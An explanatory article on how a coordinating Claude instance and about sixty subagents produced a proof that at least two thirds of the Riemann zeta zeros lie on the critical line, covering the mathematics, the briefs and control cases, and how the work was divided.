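# How sixty Claude agents worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026

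## The task, the result and the records of the run

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the prime numbers that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. In late July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked Claude, the company's large language model, to "take a real stab" at it. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but on a second attempt in early August it proved a weaker result, that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, where the hypothesis places all of them. Earlier work had reached about 41.7%. The hypothesis stayed open until November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

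The model was an unreleased research version of Claude. The instance that talked with Sumner launched about sixty more instances of itself, gave each one a written assignment and read what came back. Anthropic's announcement, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 10 August.

### The zeta function and its zeros

The zeta function takes a complex number *s*, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the value is an infinite sum:

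ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime number *p*. This links the function to the primes. Riemann extended the function to every complex number except *s* = 1 and studied its zeros, the inputs at which the output is 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to locate, and mathematicians call them trivial. There are infinitely many other zeros, called nontrivial, and each has a real part between 0 and 1.

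The complex numbers can be pictured as a plane, with the real part running across and the imaginary part running up. The nontrivial zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the imaginary part of a zero is its height. The critical line runs up the middle of the strip, where the real part is exactly one half. The first zero above the horizontal axis is on the critical line, at a height of about 14.13. Riemann thought it "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) that all the others are too, a remark that *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) quotes in the original German.

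Number theorists care where the zeros are because each one affects how the primes are distributed. Riemann found a formula for the number of primes up to *x*, with a smooth main term and a series of oscillating corrections, one for each zero. The correction from a zero with real part β grows roughly like *x*^β, so a zero far to the right of the critical line would make the primes much more irregular than they appear to be. If every zero is on the line, every correction grows roughly like √*x*, and no other arrangement of the zeros could make the largest corrections grow more slowly.

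The reason is a symmetry of the zeta function. Every zero to the right of the critical line is matched by another at the same height and the same distance to the left. Off-line zeros therefore come in pairs, while an on-line zero is its own mirror image. Claude's proof depends on this pairing.

A zero can also count more than once, as 3 does when it is a double root of (*x* − 3)². The number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity, and a zero of multiplicity 1 is called simple. Every known nontrivial zero of the zeta function is simple, but nobody has proved that they all are, so mathematicians specify whether a theorem in this area concerns all zeros, distinct zeros or simple ones.

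### What a bound on the proportion means

The number of nontrivial zeros with height between 0 and *T*, written *N*(*T*), is roughly (*T*/2π) log *T*. The number of those zeros that lie on the critical line is written *N*₀(*T*). A lower bound on the proportion concerns the ratio *N*₀(*T*)/*N*(*T*) as *T* grows without limit. "At least two thirds" means that for any positive margin, however small, the ratio is at least two thirds minus that margin for all sufficiently large *T*.

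A proportion theorem provides a different kind of knowledge from a computation. *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025) reports that Platt and Trudgian showed in 2021, by a rigorous computation, that all 12,363,153,437,138 zeros up to a height of about three trillion are simple and on the line. The computation gives no information about the infinitely many zeros above that height. A proportion theorem covers those zeros but leaves some of them unaccounted for.

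Claude's theorem gives only a lower bound on the proportion of zeros on the line. The remaining third may also lie there, but the method cannot show it. Even a lower bound of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. If about √*T* of the zeros up to height *T* were off the line, there would be infinitely many exceptions, but their share of the total would shrink to zero as *T* grew, so the proportion on the line would still be 100%. Howlett makes the same point in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* (*Scientific American*, 12 August 2026) and quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who saw no way to get from approaches of this kind to the hypothesis itself.

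### The record before and after

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line, but their share of all the zeros could still have been zero. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is positive. Norman Levinson used a new method in 1974 to prove that it exceeds one third, and Brian Conrey developed that method further and passed two fifths in 1989. Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler passed five twelfths in 2020, with an exact figure of 0.417293 according to Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. Work on Levinson's method had raised the proven share by a little over eight percentage points in 46 years, and Claude's result raised it by about twenty-five more.

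It did so by a different approach, which also began in the 1970s. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery studied how the zeros are spaced relative to one another and deduced that at least two thirds of them are simple. His proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so it could not be evidence for where the zeros lie. But only part of the proof needed that assumption. Montgomery used the primes to compute a certain sum over pairs of zeros, and he could do this without the hypothesis. He needed it only when he returned to the zeros and relied on every term in the sum being nonnegative, because zeros off the line can make some terms negative.

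Several mathematicians had recently re-examined this argument. Farzad Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, proved versions of Montgomery's formula that hold wherever the zeros are. In November 2025 Goldston and Suriajaya showed that if someone could remove the hypothesis from Montgomery's proof about simple zeros, the same argument would also show that two thirds of the zeros are on the critical line. The figure of two thirds and a clear description of the obstacle were therefore in print nine months before Claude's agents overcame it.

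*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) proves the final theorem: at least two thirds of the zeros, counted with multiplicity, are both simple and on the critical line, and the number of distinct zeros is at least five sixths of the total. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, verified the proof and take responsibility for the paper, but they credit the argument to Claude.

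Both figures rise slightly with a better choice of test function. A test function is a kind of probe through which the proof examines the zeros, and the prover is free to choose its shape. A flat shape gives two thirds. A shape that follows a piece of a cosine curve gives

3/2 − (1/√2) cot(1/√2) = 0.67250…

and this is the 67.25%, or 67.2%, that appears in most descriptions of the result. Montgomery and Taylor had found the same constant in the 1970s, again on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Lamzouri, who had no part in the original work, published a simpler proof of the same bound in September. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct* (2026) then moved it up by a tenth of a percentage point.

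The size of the improvement depends on which zeros are counted. Alpöge and Furman compare their bound for simple zeros on the line with a previous record of five twelfths, but that record was for all zeros on the line, simple or not. Lamzouri gives the record for simple zeros on the line as 0.407511, so the improvement was slightly larger than the paper suggests. For distinct zeros, Alpöge and Furman give the old record as 0.6603, but Lamzouri cites a theorem of Ki and Lee that had already established more than 70%, so the improvement was smaller than the paper suggests.

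### Agents, subagents and Claude Code

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes and returns the output to it, so that it can continue from there. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times without a person stepping in. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, runs Claude in this way. It lets the model run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, and launch further instances of itself.

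An instance launched in this way is called a subagent. It is the same model, but it starts with an empty memory. It receives a brief, which is the written instructions for its one task, and can read any files the brief points it to. It does not see the conversation that led to its launch or the other subagents. When it finishes, it returns a report. The instance that writes the briefs and receives the reports is the coordinator, which Anthropic's documents also call the orchestrator. In August, only the coordinator exchanged messages with Sumner.

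Anthropic measures the volume of work in output tokens, the units of text a model writes, each about three quarters of a word. The two attempts together produced 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words, most of which no person can have read at the time.

### From late July to 10 August

The first attempt took place in late July. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* reports that on the order of a thousand short-lived agents collected ideas and tried to refute them. They generated over six hundred ideas, of which 106 survived as consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof.

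The second session began about ten days later on the same machine, with the files from the first still on disk. It must have started around midnight UTC, at the start of 3 August, because Sumner's request for "more ideas and directions" was logged at 21:10 UTC that day and Anthropic's long account places it about twenty-one hours into the session. The other approximate times below are counted from that start.

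| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | First session: over six hundred ideas, no proof |
| 3 August, about 00:00 | Second session opens |
| 3 August, 21:29 | The coordinator launches the subagent E2 |
| 4 August, 01:03 | E2 returns an argument that at least half of the zeros are on the line |
| 4 August | A second subagent, E2-pairs, finds the argument for two thirds |
| 4 August, about 14:00 | Final draft of the session's paper, 26 pages |
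| 5 August, about 06:00 | Second session ends, after 54 hours |
| 10 August | Anthropic announces the result |

The announcement describes the second session as a day and a half of work, which is closer to the 38 hours from the opening message to the final draft than to the full 54 hours.

### What the records contain and what they leave out

All the evidence about how the agents worked comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its model appears. Press reports do not add an independent view of the run. Howlett takes the description of it from the company's announcement, and the outside mathematicians in that article comment on the result. The evidence for the theorem is much stronger, because Lamzouri's proof reaches the same bound without using Claude's construction. A reader who distrusted Anthropic's account of the run would still have good reason to believe the mathematics.

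The shortest account is Appendix B of the paper by Alpöge and Furman, which covers both sessions, the main steps and the checking in a few pages. It names two longer companion documents as authoritative wherever the details differ. Appendix B lists roughly sixty agents for the two sessions together, but one of the longer documents lists about a thousand for the first session and roughly sixty for the second, and those figures should prevail. Alpöge and Furman also offer the complete session transcript on request, with internal identifiers removed.

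The paper, dated 21 August, differs from what the agents wrote during the session. Alpöge and Furman condensed the argument and placed it in the context of earlier research. Claude's own preprint is a separate document with a different title. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct* (2026) lists it in its bibliography under the author name "Claude (Anthropic)". The draft that first circulated also had a weaker result, with two thirds of the zeros on the line but only one half both simple and on the line.

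The first companion document, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, is a 95-page account that Claude wrote from the logs. According to a note on its first page, no human wrote or edited the text, and nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it. This caveat applies to the runs' working and intermediate claims, as preserved in the logs, and not to the published paper. The opening chapter follows the coordinator, and two further parts recount the runs that found the one-half and two-thirds arguments.

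This is a model's history of its own work, and it deserves the same caution as any participant's memoir. It is somewhat reassuring that the account contradicts the coordinator's version of events in places. Twice, for example, the coordinator credited a contribution to the wrong subagent, and the account corrects the attribution from the logs. But a reader without the logs cannot tell how many such errors remain.

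The second companion document, Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), is the closest to raw evidence. It is a 68-page annotated transcript of E2's run, with a time for each of its 54 messages. It includes the brief, the notes and proofs that E2 wrote to disk, and its final report in E2's own words. Summaries that Claude wrote afterwards replace 47 of the 53 tool calls, including almost all of the numerical scripts, and sixteen redactions remove details of Anthropic's computer systems. Claude also wrote the explanatory notes. The transcript includes only some of the messages from the coordinator's conversation with Sumner.

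The most serious gap is the model's private reasoning, which Claude generates for itself before it acts. The exported file contains 35 blocks of it, all empty except for a coded signature. Anthropic attributes this to how the session was recorded, not to later deletion. The transcript therefore lacks the reasoning behind the one-half argument, which E2 set down whole in a single message at 23:48 on 3 August, after about 37 minutes in which it wrote almost nothing. The run that reached two thirds had a silence of 91 minutes, and Appendix B lists no annotated transcript of that run, so the main source for the larger of the two steps is Claude's retelling.

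## How the coordinator ran the other agents

According to Anthropic's long account, the coordinator did almost no mathematics itself during the second session. It wrote briefs for the other agents and used each report they sent back to help decide what to try next. The timed transcript of E2, the subagent that found the one-half argument, shows one such cycle in detail.

### One cycle, from brief to report

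On the evening of 3 August, a quarter of an hour after Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator replied with seven research directions and said it would launch four of them. It then wrote a brief for each. A typical brief set a target, described the mathematical objects to use, listed earlier reports to read first and gave the coordinator's forecast of the outcome. The brief for E2 was 6,135 characters long. Others in Anthropic's transcript range from 3,657 characters, for a referee, to 26,052, for a subagent called R2c.

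The coordinator did some of its own thinking while writing these documents. It told Sumner that it had found a possible construction while writing R2c's brief, and it changed the assignment from searching for a construction to testing that one. It reported something similar the next morning, after writing the brief for E2-pairs.

At 21:29 the coordinator launched E2 with a command that had four fields: a name, a short description, the type of agent and the brief. Five seconds later Claude Code confirmed that E2 was running in the background, so the coordinator could carry on with other work.

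In the brief, the coordinator told E2 to put all substantive reasoning into files, to start its report within its first ten tool calls and to keep each message under 1,500 tokens. E2 created a directory for itself, spent about five minutes reading the files that the brief pointed to, and then worked alone until one in the morning. It kept its working notes, its report and a proof for referees in separate files, next to its numerical scripts and tables.

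In the brief, the coordinator also limited the final message to 300 words and asked for the verdict first. At 01:03, E2 returned a 1,907-character message that began with "PARTIAL", followed by a list of files and four numbered findings. The message reached the coordinator's conversation twelve seconds later, while the rest of E2's three and a half hours of work stayed on disk.

Within three minutes the coordinator had told Sumner what E2 claimed and where it expected the argument to fail. It launched the first referee at 01:07 and the third at 01:11, which brought the number of subagents at work to five.

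The coordinator could send a message to a subagent that had stopped, and the subagent would resume with its earlier work in memory. E2-pairs finished its argument this way after a server error.

### What each party could see

None of Sumner's messages went directly to E2 or E2-pairs. The evidence for E2-pairs is better than Appendix B of the paper suggests. The appendix mentions one annotated transcript, but the file containing it also has a second, 48-page transcript of the run that reached two thirds. Both transcripts omit the model's private reasoning.

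A subagent could learn what Sumner had asked for, or what the coordinator thought of other lines of work, only from its brief or the files it opened.

E2 knew that other agents existed, because an automatic notice gave it 31 names it could message. One name, "main", was the coordinator's, and two belonged to agents that an interruption had cancelled before they did any work. The list for E2-pairs had 45 names. Neither subagent wrote to any of the others, and the only message E2-pairs received during its run was the coordinator's instruction to resume.

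The coordinator could open any file on the machine, but it usually read only the subagents' final messages. At the two decisive moments, though, it read E2's proof and later the inequality that E2-pairs had left on disk, and checked both itself. Reading only final messages kept a lot of material out of its conversation but left it dependent on summaries, which may have contributed to its mistakes about which subagent had supplied which idea.

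The coordinator made no network requests during the session. It knew about the literature from its training, from files on the machine or from subagents that had looked things up. Alpöge and Furman report that Claude downloaded and read 54 papers over the two sessions. E2 did not use network access. It cited papers from memory and marked several of the citations as unchecked.

The subagents shared a file system, so they were not fully isolated from one another. E2 found a table of zeros in the directory of a subagent that its brief had not mentioned. E2-pairs opened the unfinished report of a subagent working on a neighbouring problem, to avoid repeating its work. The coordinator told referees not to read one another's files and relied on them to obey; the two transcripts show no sign of a technical barrier.

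A few subagents also launched helpers of their own. The long account counts four such cases: three literature searches and one referee.

### What Claude Code provides

Most of the separation between agents is standard in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parent conversation passes only the prompt to an ordinary subagent. In this session, that prompt was the brief. Anthropic therefore advises users to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in the prompt. Claude Code adds the list of other agents automatically when a subagent has the tool for sending messages.

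It is also standard for a subagent to return only its final message to the agent that launched it. Its commands and their results stay inside its own conversation, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who launch subagents from their own programs. Anthropic's overview of subagents presents this as a way to save context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The coordinator would have used up much of its context if every script and table from fifty-eight runs had gone into its conversation.

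Every launch printed in the transcripts used the "general-purpose" subagent, which is built into Claude Code and needs no setup. Built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that launched them, according to Anthropic's page on creating subagents. Claude Code can also launch a fork, which is a subagent that inherits its parent's whole conversation. A fork of the coordinator would have known the session's history, but it would also have inherited the coordinator's opinions about which ideas were promising. E2 and E2-pairs learned only those opinions that their briefs expressed.

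The coordinator, not the software, determined how to use these features for mathematics. It decided how much of its own reasoning to put into a brief, which earlier reports a subagent should read, where the subagent should store its work, how short the final message should be, and when a result needed referees. It also wrote the instructions for testing an idea.

### The standing instructions

Alpöge and Furman list three instructions that the coordinator gave to the agents in its parallel search. The agents had to write out a chain of reasoning, not just a claim. They had to test any proposed mechanism on control cases, which are functions or number systems for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. They also had to name the first step that was not fully justified.

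The first and third instructions made failed attempts useful. An agent that learns which step failed, rather than only that the approach did not work, can avoid repeating the failure or look for a way around it. The coordinator told one subagent, R4, that the value of its task would lie in "the sharpest failure point". R4 reported "no viable candidate", with formulas, code and measurements that showed where its construction broke down.

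The coordinator applied the rules less uniformly than Appendix B implies. According to the long account, "nearly every" research brief demanded control cases, but the two that mattered most, for E2 and E2-pairs, did not. The transcripts print both briefs in full, and neither mentions a function for which the hypothesis fails. E2's brief warned of one way the method might turn out to be empty, and the brief for E2-pairs asked for numerical checks of particular formulas. E2 tested its argument on invented sets of zeros, some with none on the critical line, but it was a referee who later tested it on the standard control functions.

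### The control cases

A control case is a test with a known answer. Suppose an agent believes it has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that uses only certain properties of the zeta function. If another function has all of those properties but also has zeros off the critical line, the same proof would establish something false about that function. The agent then knows the proof contains a mistake, even before finding the faulty step. The coordinator used several kinds of control because each shares different properties with the zeta function.

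The Davenport–Heilbronn function is an infinite sum like the one that defines the zeta function, except that the numerators repeat a cycle of five numbers instead of all being 1. Its zeros have the same mirror symmetry about the critical line, but it has no product over the primes, and infinitely many of its zeros are off the line. An argument that relies on the symmetry alone therefore can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it would apply equally to this function.

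An Epstein zeta function is built from a quadratic expression in two whole numbers. For *m*² + 5*n*², it is the sum of 1/(*m*² + 5*n*²)^*s* over all pairs (*m*, *n*) except (0, 0). This expression has "class number two", meaning there is one other, essentially different expression with the same discriminant, 2*m*² + 2*mn* + 3*n*². Because there is more than one such expression, the function built from *m*² + 5*n*² alone has no product over the primes, and it too has zeros off the line. Its coefficients count the ways of writing a number in the form *m*² + 5*n*², so none is negative, whereas some of the Davenport–Heilbronn coefficients are. An argument that combines the symmetry with nonnegative coefficients would therefore pass the first test but fail this one.

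Beurling systems, named after the Swedish mathematician Arne Beurling, work the opposite way. Their designer chooses an increasing sequence of real numbers greater than 1, treats them as the primes and multiplies them together to obtain the "integers". The resulting zeta function has a product over its primes by construction, but it generally lacks the mirror symmetry, and the designer can give it a zero off the line. An argument for the Riemann hypothesis that depends on the product alone must fail, because it would also apply to such a system.

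The construction that the coordinator found while writing R2c's brief was of this kind. It started from the ordinary primes and deleted each prime *p* at random with probability

2*p*^(β−1) (1 + cos(γ log *p*))

where β lies between one half and 1. The coordinator expected the deletions to produce zeros at β and at β ± *i*γ, off the critical line, in a number system that still closely resembled the ordinary integers. It labelled the idea "unverified" and gave it to R2c to check. The long account describes the eventual outcome as essentially a known theorem.

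The last kind, a fake Weil polynomial, comes from a setting in which the analogue of the hypothesis is true. André Weil proved in the 1940s that every curve over a finite field with *q* elements has an associated polynomial whose roots all have absolute value √*q*. A fake one has the right algebraic form but does not come from a curve. For *q* = 2, the polynomial *x*² − 3*x* + 2 has whole-number coefficients and two roots whose product is 2, as the form requires, but its roots, 1 and 2, do not have absolute value √2. Many attempts on the Riemann hypothesis try to adapt Weil's proof to the zeta function. This control shows whether such an attempt uses the geometry of the curve or only the form of the polynomial.

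After the first waves of subagents returned, the coordinator concluded from these tests that only one combination of properties passed every control: the equation behind the mirror symmetry, the product at every prime, and a limit on the size of the coefficients. A subagent called R0 then turned the controls into a checking program, which rejected all 106 ideas that had survived the first session. Passing the controls was much weaker evidence than failing them, because an argument can have a mistake that none of the chosen functions exposes.

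### Files as shared memory

Subagents did not talk to one another, so they shared information through files. The coordinator rarely had to copy an earlier result into a brief, because it could name a directory for the new subagent to read. It also pointed subagents to the record of the first session as a list of ideas not to repeat.

R4's result shows how this worked, and how slowly it could work. In the first half of the session the coordinator had asked R4 to build a mathematical space whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis. R4 worked from a formula that estimates how densely the zeros are packed at height τ, using only the primes up to a limit *X*:

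ν(τ) = θ′(τ)/π − (1/π) Σ Λ(*n*) *n*^(−1/2) cos(τ log *n*), summed over *n* ≤ *X*

The first term is the smooth average density. In the second term, Λ(*n*) equals log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, so each prime power adds a wave that sharpens the estimate.

A true density cannot be negative, but R4 found that this one was negative on 21% to 38% of the part of the critical line it examined. An operator that R4 built from the formula had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues. R4 summed this up by calling its space "Kreĭn, not Hilbert". A Kreĭn space, unlike a Hilbert space, can contain vectors whose squared length is negative. R4's construction would have implied the hypothesis only if the space had been a Hilbert space.

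The coordinator told Sumner that this route was no easier than the hypothesis itself and did nothing more with the result for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for new approaches. It then saw that the negative part might be useful, because if each pair of off-line zeros accounted for one negative direction, a limit on the number of negative directions would also limit the number of such pairs. The coordinator based E2's brief on this idea and told E2 to read R4's report, notes and code.

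The delay shows a weakness in the arrangement. Any subagent could have opened R4's directory, but each had its own task and little reason to look there. In practice, a finding moved from one line of work to another when the coordinator thought of a connection, and this time it thought of one only after Sumner prompted it.

Having R4's files mattered as much to E2 as having the idea. E2's brief stated R4's interpretation as fact, but less than an hour into its run, E2 concluded from the files that the interpretation was wrong because the negative eigenvalues belonged to a different operator from the one the brief was about. E2 kept R4's formula for the density and discarded the conclusion R4 had drawn from it. This correction would have been much harder if E2 had received only a short summary of R4's work.

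### Where the arrangement strained

Technical problems interrupted some runs. Three subagents in the first wave hit a limit on how much they could write, and the coordinator restarted them with a message. Later briefs capped each message at 1,500 tokens, apparently in response, although the records do not give the reason. Another subagent stalled on an infrastructure fault, and the coordinator launched a replacement under a new identity. E2-pairs stopped in the middle of its report, but its central proof survived because it had been saving its work to disk.

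The computer was another bottleneck. It had 64 processor cores, and when E2 measured the load, an average of about 384 processes were running or waiting to run, or six per core. The transcript does not show how many of them belonged to other subagents. E2's first large experiment hit a ten-minute time limit without producing a result. A test calculation on a matrix with 558 rows took eight seconds when the software tried to spread the work over many cores, but about 0.03 seconds on a single core.

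E2 lost about twenty minutes to this problem and accidentally made it worse. Its command to stop the old experiment probably also matched the shell running it, so the shell died before it could apply the corrections that followed. E2 repeated the mistake four more times during the run without working out the cause. Separately, the briefs called for report files, but subagents in Claude Code were supposed to return text, so the subagents wrote the files through shell commands.

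## How the work was divided among the agents

In the first session, about a thousand agents each did a small job in a pipeline. In the second, the coordinator gave each of sixty subagents a larger task, such as a line of research or a claim to check. Most of the sixty set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, and fewer than a third did any work on the theorem that Anthropic announced.

### The first session

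According to Anthropic's announcement, the late-July pipeline had 650 ideas, so there were more agents than ideas. The agents tried to refute the ideas but could not refute 106 of them, about one in six. For each of these, they saved a paragraph to disk explaining what they had actually established.

Before launching anything, the coordinator of the second session read a one-line summary of every survivor and sorted them into four classes. Some restated known theorems. Some were finite numerical checks, which agreed with the hypothesis but could not prove it. The first session's reviewers had described others as "nearly tautological". The rest were equivalent to the hypothesis, so proving one would be as hard as proving the hypothesis itself.

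André Weil found the best-known equivalence of this kind, and many of the later subagents ran into it. The Weil form is a quadratic expression in a test function, and it can be computed either from the zeros of the zeta function or from the primes. Weil showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the form is nonnegative for every test function, a property mathematicians call Weil positivity.

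According to Anthropic's long account, neither the one-half nor the two-thirds argument came from the first session's output, which the coordinator used only as a list of things not to repeat. One possible link is that several entries on the list described Weil positivity in terms of the signs of a finite matrix's eigenvalues, which is close to the idea the coordinator later gave E2. The logs do not show whether those entries prompted that idea.

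The first session covered 650 ideas and used a thousand agents. The sixty agents in the second session worked on far fewer ideas at greater length. Press coverage has merged the two sessions, with Howlett describing Claude as trying 650 ideas and having sixty agents vet them.

### The opening waves

The coordinator opened thirteen lines of attack in the first half hour of the second session. Three were established programmes for proving the hypothesis, though two of these never ran because Sumner interrupted them two minutes after launch. The coordinator asked the subagents on three more to invent a method. The other seven explored new areas, three of which Sumner suggested.

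One of those seven, N7, looked for theorems that would explain why the 106 survivors had all failed in similar ways, instead of attacking the hypothesis directly. It also assembled a collection of artificial number systems in which the hypothesis is false. The coordinator drew on this collection for the control cases in most of its later briefs.

A few hours later the coordinator launched a smaller wave of five subagents to measure how far existing methods could go, and then a sixth to follow up on one of their results. If they found a precise limit on a method, the coordinator would at least know where not to look.

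In every attack in these two waves, the subagent showed that the idea could not work, found a limit that the method could not pass, or reduced the problem to a statement at least as strong as the hypothesis. According to the coordinator, the first substantial step of every route turned out to be Weil positivity or something equivalent to it. Alpöge and Furman quote the coordinator as describing the overall result to Sumner as "convergence onto the known hard core, not a crack in it".

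### Four lines that failed

The subagent N5 worked on a geometric version of the problem. The modular surface is a curved surface with one infinitely long, narrowing end, and closed curves called horocycles loop around that end. Longer horocycles spread more evenly over the surface. Don Zagier showed around 1980 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the unevenness of a horocycle of length 1/*y* shrinks roughly like *y*^(3/4). N5 tried to prove a fast enough rate directly, but could not get the exponent above one half.

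N6 tried to use the primes to prove that particular regions contain no zeros. It looked for test functions that give a nonnegative weight to a zero anywhere in the critical strip. The explicit formula, which relates zeros to primes, then gives the total weight of all the zeros. No zero can lie at a point where its weight would exceed that total.

N6 found a complete description of these test functions, and with it the reason they are weak. For a zero at distance *a* from the critical line, the weight is at most

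1/cos(π*a*)

times the weight of a point on the line at the same height. Near the line this factor is close to 1, so a single off-line zero cannot stand out among the many ordinary zeros nearby. The factor becomes large only as *a* approaches one half, at the edge of the strip. N6 could therefore certify only a thin collar along the edge, with a width of order 1/log *T* at height *T*. Mathematicians have known a zero-free region of that shape since 1899. N6 did certify one small new patch, at a height of about ten trillion.

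D1 came closer to a new result. It studied Eisenstein series, which are functions attached to groups of matrices. Their formulas contain ratios of zeta values, so a zero of the zeta function in a denominator would produce a pole, a point where the function becomes infinite. For two of the groups, D1 found that the poles produced by zeros with real part between two thirds and 1 would meet a criterion due to Robert Langlands. If such zeros had really produced those poles, the argument would have ruled out every zero in that range. At the time, nobody had proved that a vertical strip of any fixed width inside the critical strip was free of zeros.

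But the symmetry of the zeta function makes two factors in the formula cancel exactly, so the poles never appear. That evening the coordinator launched another subagent, E1, to look for a group in which the cancellation fails. It rated the idea "Low probability, enormous payoff, finite computation", according to Anthropic's transcripts. E1 was still running almost fifteen hours later, and the factors cancelled in every case it examined.

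The last of the four lines concerned exponential sums, which add up many points on a circle and are small when the points are spread evenly. The widest known zero-free region depends on estimates of such sums, and the standard proof loses a logarithm, which X1 tried to recover. X1 and its follow-up, X2, reduced the problem to a question about when these sums can be large, and proved that the usual counting methods could not answer it. The coordinator then gave the question to E3, which tried tools from additive combinatorics (the study of patterns in sets of whole numbers), but the paper used none of E3's work.

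The coordinator sent claims of new theorems to referees but generally accepted reports that an idea had failed, so it would probably not have noticed if a subagent had abandoned a workable idea. R4 misread its own negative result, which shows that this risk was real.

### The six-rung ladder

After the first two waves, Sumner asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator proposed a ladder of six rungs, numbered 0 to 5, ranging from a useful tool to the hypothesis itself. Sumner asked for all of them, and the coordinator started work on the six rungs in parallel.

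| Rung | Task | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a program that tests ideas against the control cases | A program that rejected all 106 survivors |
| 1 | Improve the known limits on how many zeros can lie far from the line | Three very small improvements |
| 2 | Settle an open question about Beurling systems | An answer for continuous systems and two negative theorems for discrete ones |
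| 3 | Find a source of positivity away from the critical line | No such source, but a lemma showing where this kind of positivity takes effect |
| 4 | Build a mathematical space in which Weil positivity would be automatic | A proof that this is no easier than rung 5 |
| 5 | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | No separate subagent; the plan was to test whatever rung 4 produced |

Rung 2 concerned Beurling systems, which are built from the artificial primes that the coordinator also used as controls. The question was whether the "integers" of such a system can be spaced unusually evenly while its zeta function still has zeros off the critical line. The problem is easier in a continuous system, where the primes are spread out like a fluid instead of being separate numbers. The discrete case stayed open until that evening, when the coordinator gave R2c the idea of deleting ordinary primes at random.

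Before the launch, the coordinator said rungs 0 to 2 could produce theorems or tools, called rung 3 "a real shot" and labelled the top two a moonshot. The forecast was fairly accurate for the lower rungs, which produced a tool and some minor theorems. But the top two rungs were the most useful, because R4 was assigned rung 4, and its failure there led to E2's brief.

### Directions drawn from the day's findings

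By the evening of 3 August the coordinator had many negative reports. It based its next four directions on these instead of on the general literature, and each direction continued the work of particular subagents. For example, E1 took up D1's cancelling poles, E2 took up R4's obstacle, and E3 took up the question left by X1 and X2.

The fourth, E5, started from a numerical pattern that R2a had measured in the zeros of Epstein zeta functions, which are among the control cases. R2a had mixed two of these functions in varying proportions and tracked how the zeros left the critical line. E5 turned the pattern into a theorem, which a referee checked. The theorem had no bearing on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and the paper did not use it.

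One of the four directions led to the published result. The coordinator also proposed three others that evening, which it called "real but softer". They included a comparison between the primes and random multiplicative functions, and a search for useful positivity in the trace formula, an identity that links geometry to spectra. The coordinator never launched any of them under those names.

E2 was the thirty-first of the sixty subagents, judging by the list of names it received at launch. The division of labour changed after it reported. Of the 29 subagents launched later, ten were referees, one wrote the paper and one searched the literature. Four tried to strengthen or extend E2's result, among them E2-pairs, which found the two-thirds argument. Two others were E3 and E5. The remaining eleven worked on the hypothesis itself, mostly through Weil positivity, even though the coordinator already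 had a publishable theorem.

### Two side results

The first side result came from rung 1 of the ladder and concerned zero-density estimates. These are upper limits on how many zeros can lie more than a given distance to the right of the critical line, and mathematicians keep a table of the best estimate for each distance. R1 recomputed the table and got slightly better values on three narrow intervals. It traced the difference to a 1979 lemma by Roger Heath-Brown that the program behind the published table had left out. Two referees confirmed the improvements. The coordinator considered them worth "a short note, not a paper", but nobody wrote one during the session.

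The second concerned Weil positivity. A subagent called R4v2 measured how far the Weil form stays above zero as the test functions become wider and more primes enter the calculation, and found that the margin shrinks exponentially. Another subagent traced the pattern to work by Alain Connes and Caterina Consani. A third, CC+, produced a computer-assisted proof that the form is positive for all test functions confined to the interval from 1/3 to 3. The hypothesis requires positivity on every interval, and this one involves only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. CC+ itself judged that the result provides no evidence for the hypothesis, and no referee checked the proof during the session.

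### What the sixty agents did

Anthropic has given two breakdowns of the sixty agents. Its long account sorts them into seven groups and names every agent, while its announcement has five groups and no names. The totals match if the announcement merged two pairs of groups. The last column below counts the agents whose work was connected with the published result, including those that only checked it or wrote it up.

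| Group in the long account | Agents | Group in the announcement | Connected with the published result |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Found the two key arguments | 2 | Developed the key ideas (2) | 2 |
| Attempted the hypothesis without a result that the paper used | 30 | Tried to develop new ideas (30) | 0 |
| Useful to the paper but not part of its main proof | 6 | Contributed ideas (13, with the row below) | 6 |
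| Produced other results or tools | 7 | Contributed ideas (13, with the row above) | 0 |
| Refereed or re-derived results | 13 | Validators (13) | 8 |
| Wrote the paper | 1 | Helped write the paper (2, with the row below) | 1 |
| Searched the literature | 1 | Helped write the paper (2, with the row above) | 1 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** | **18** |

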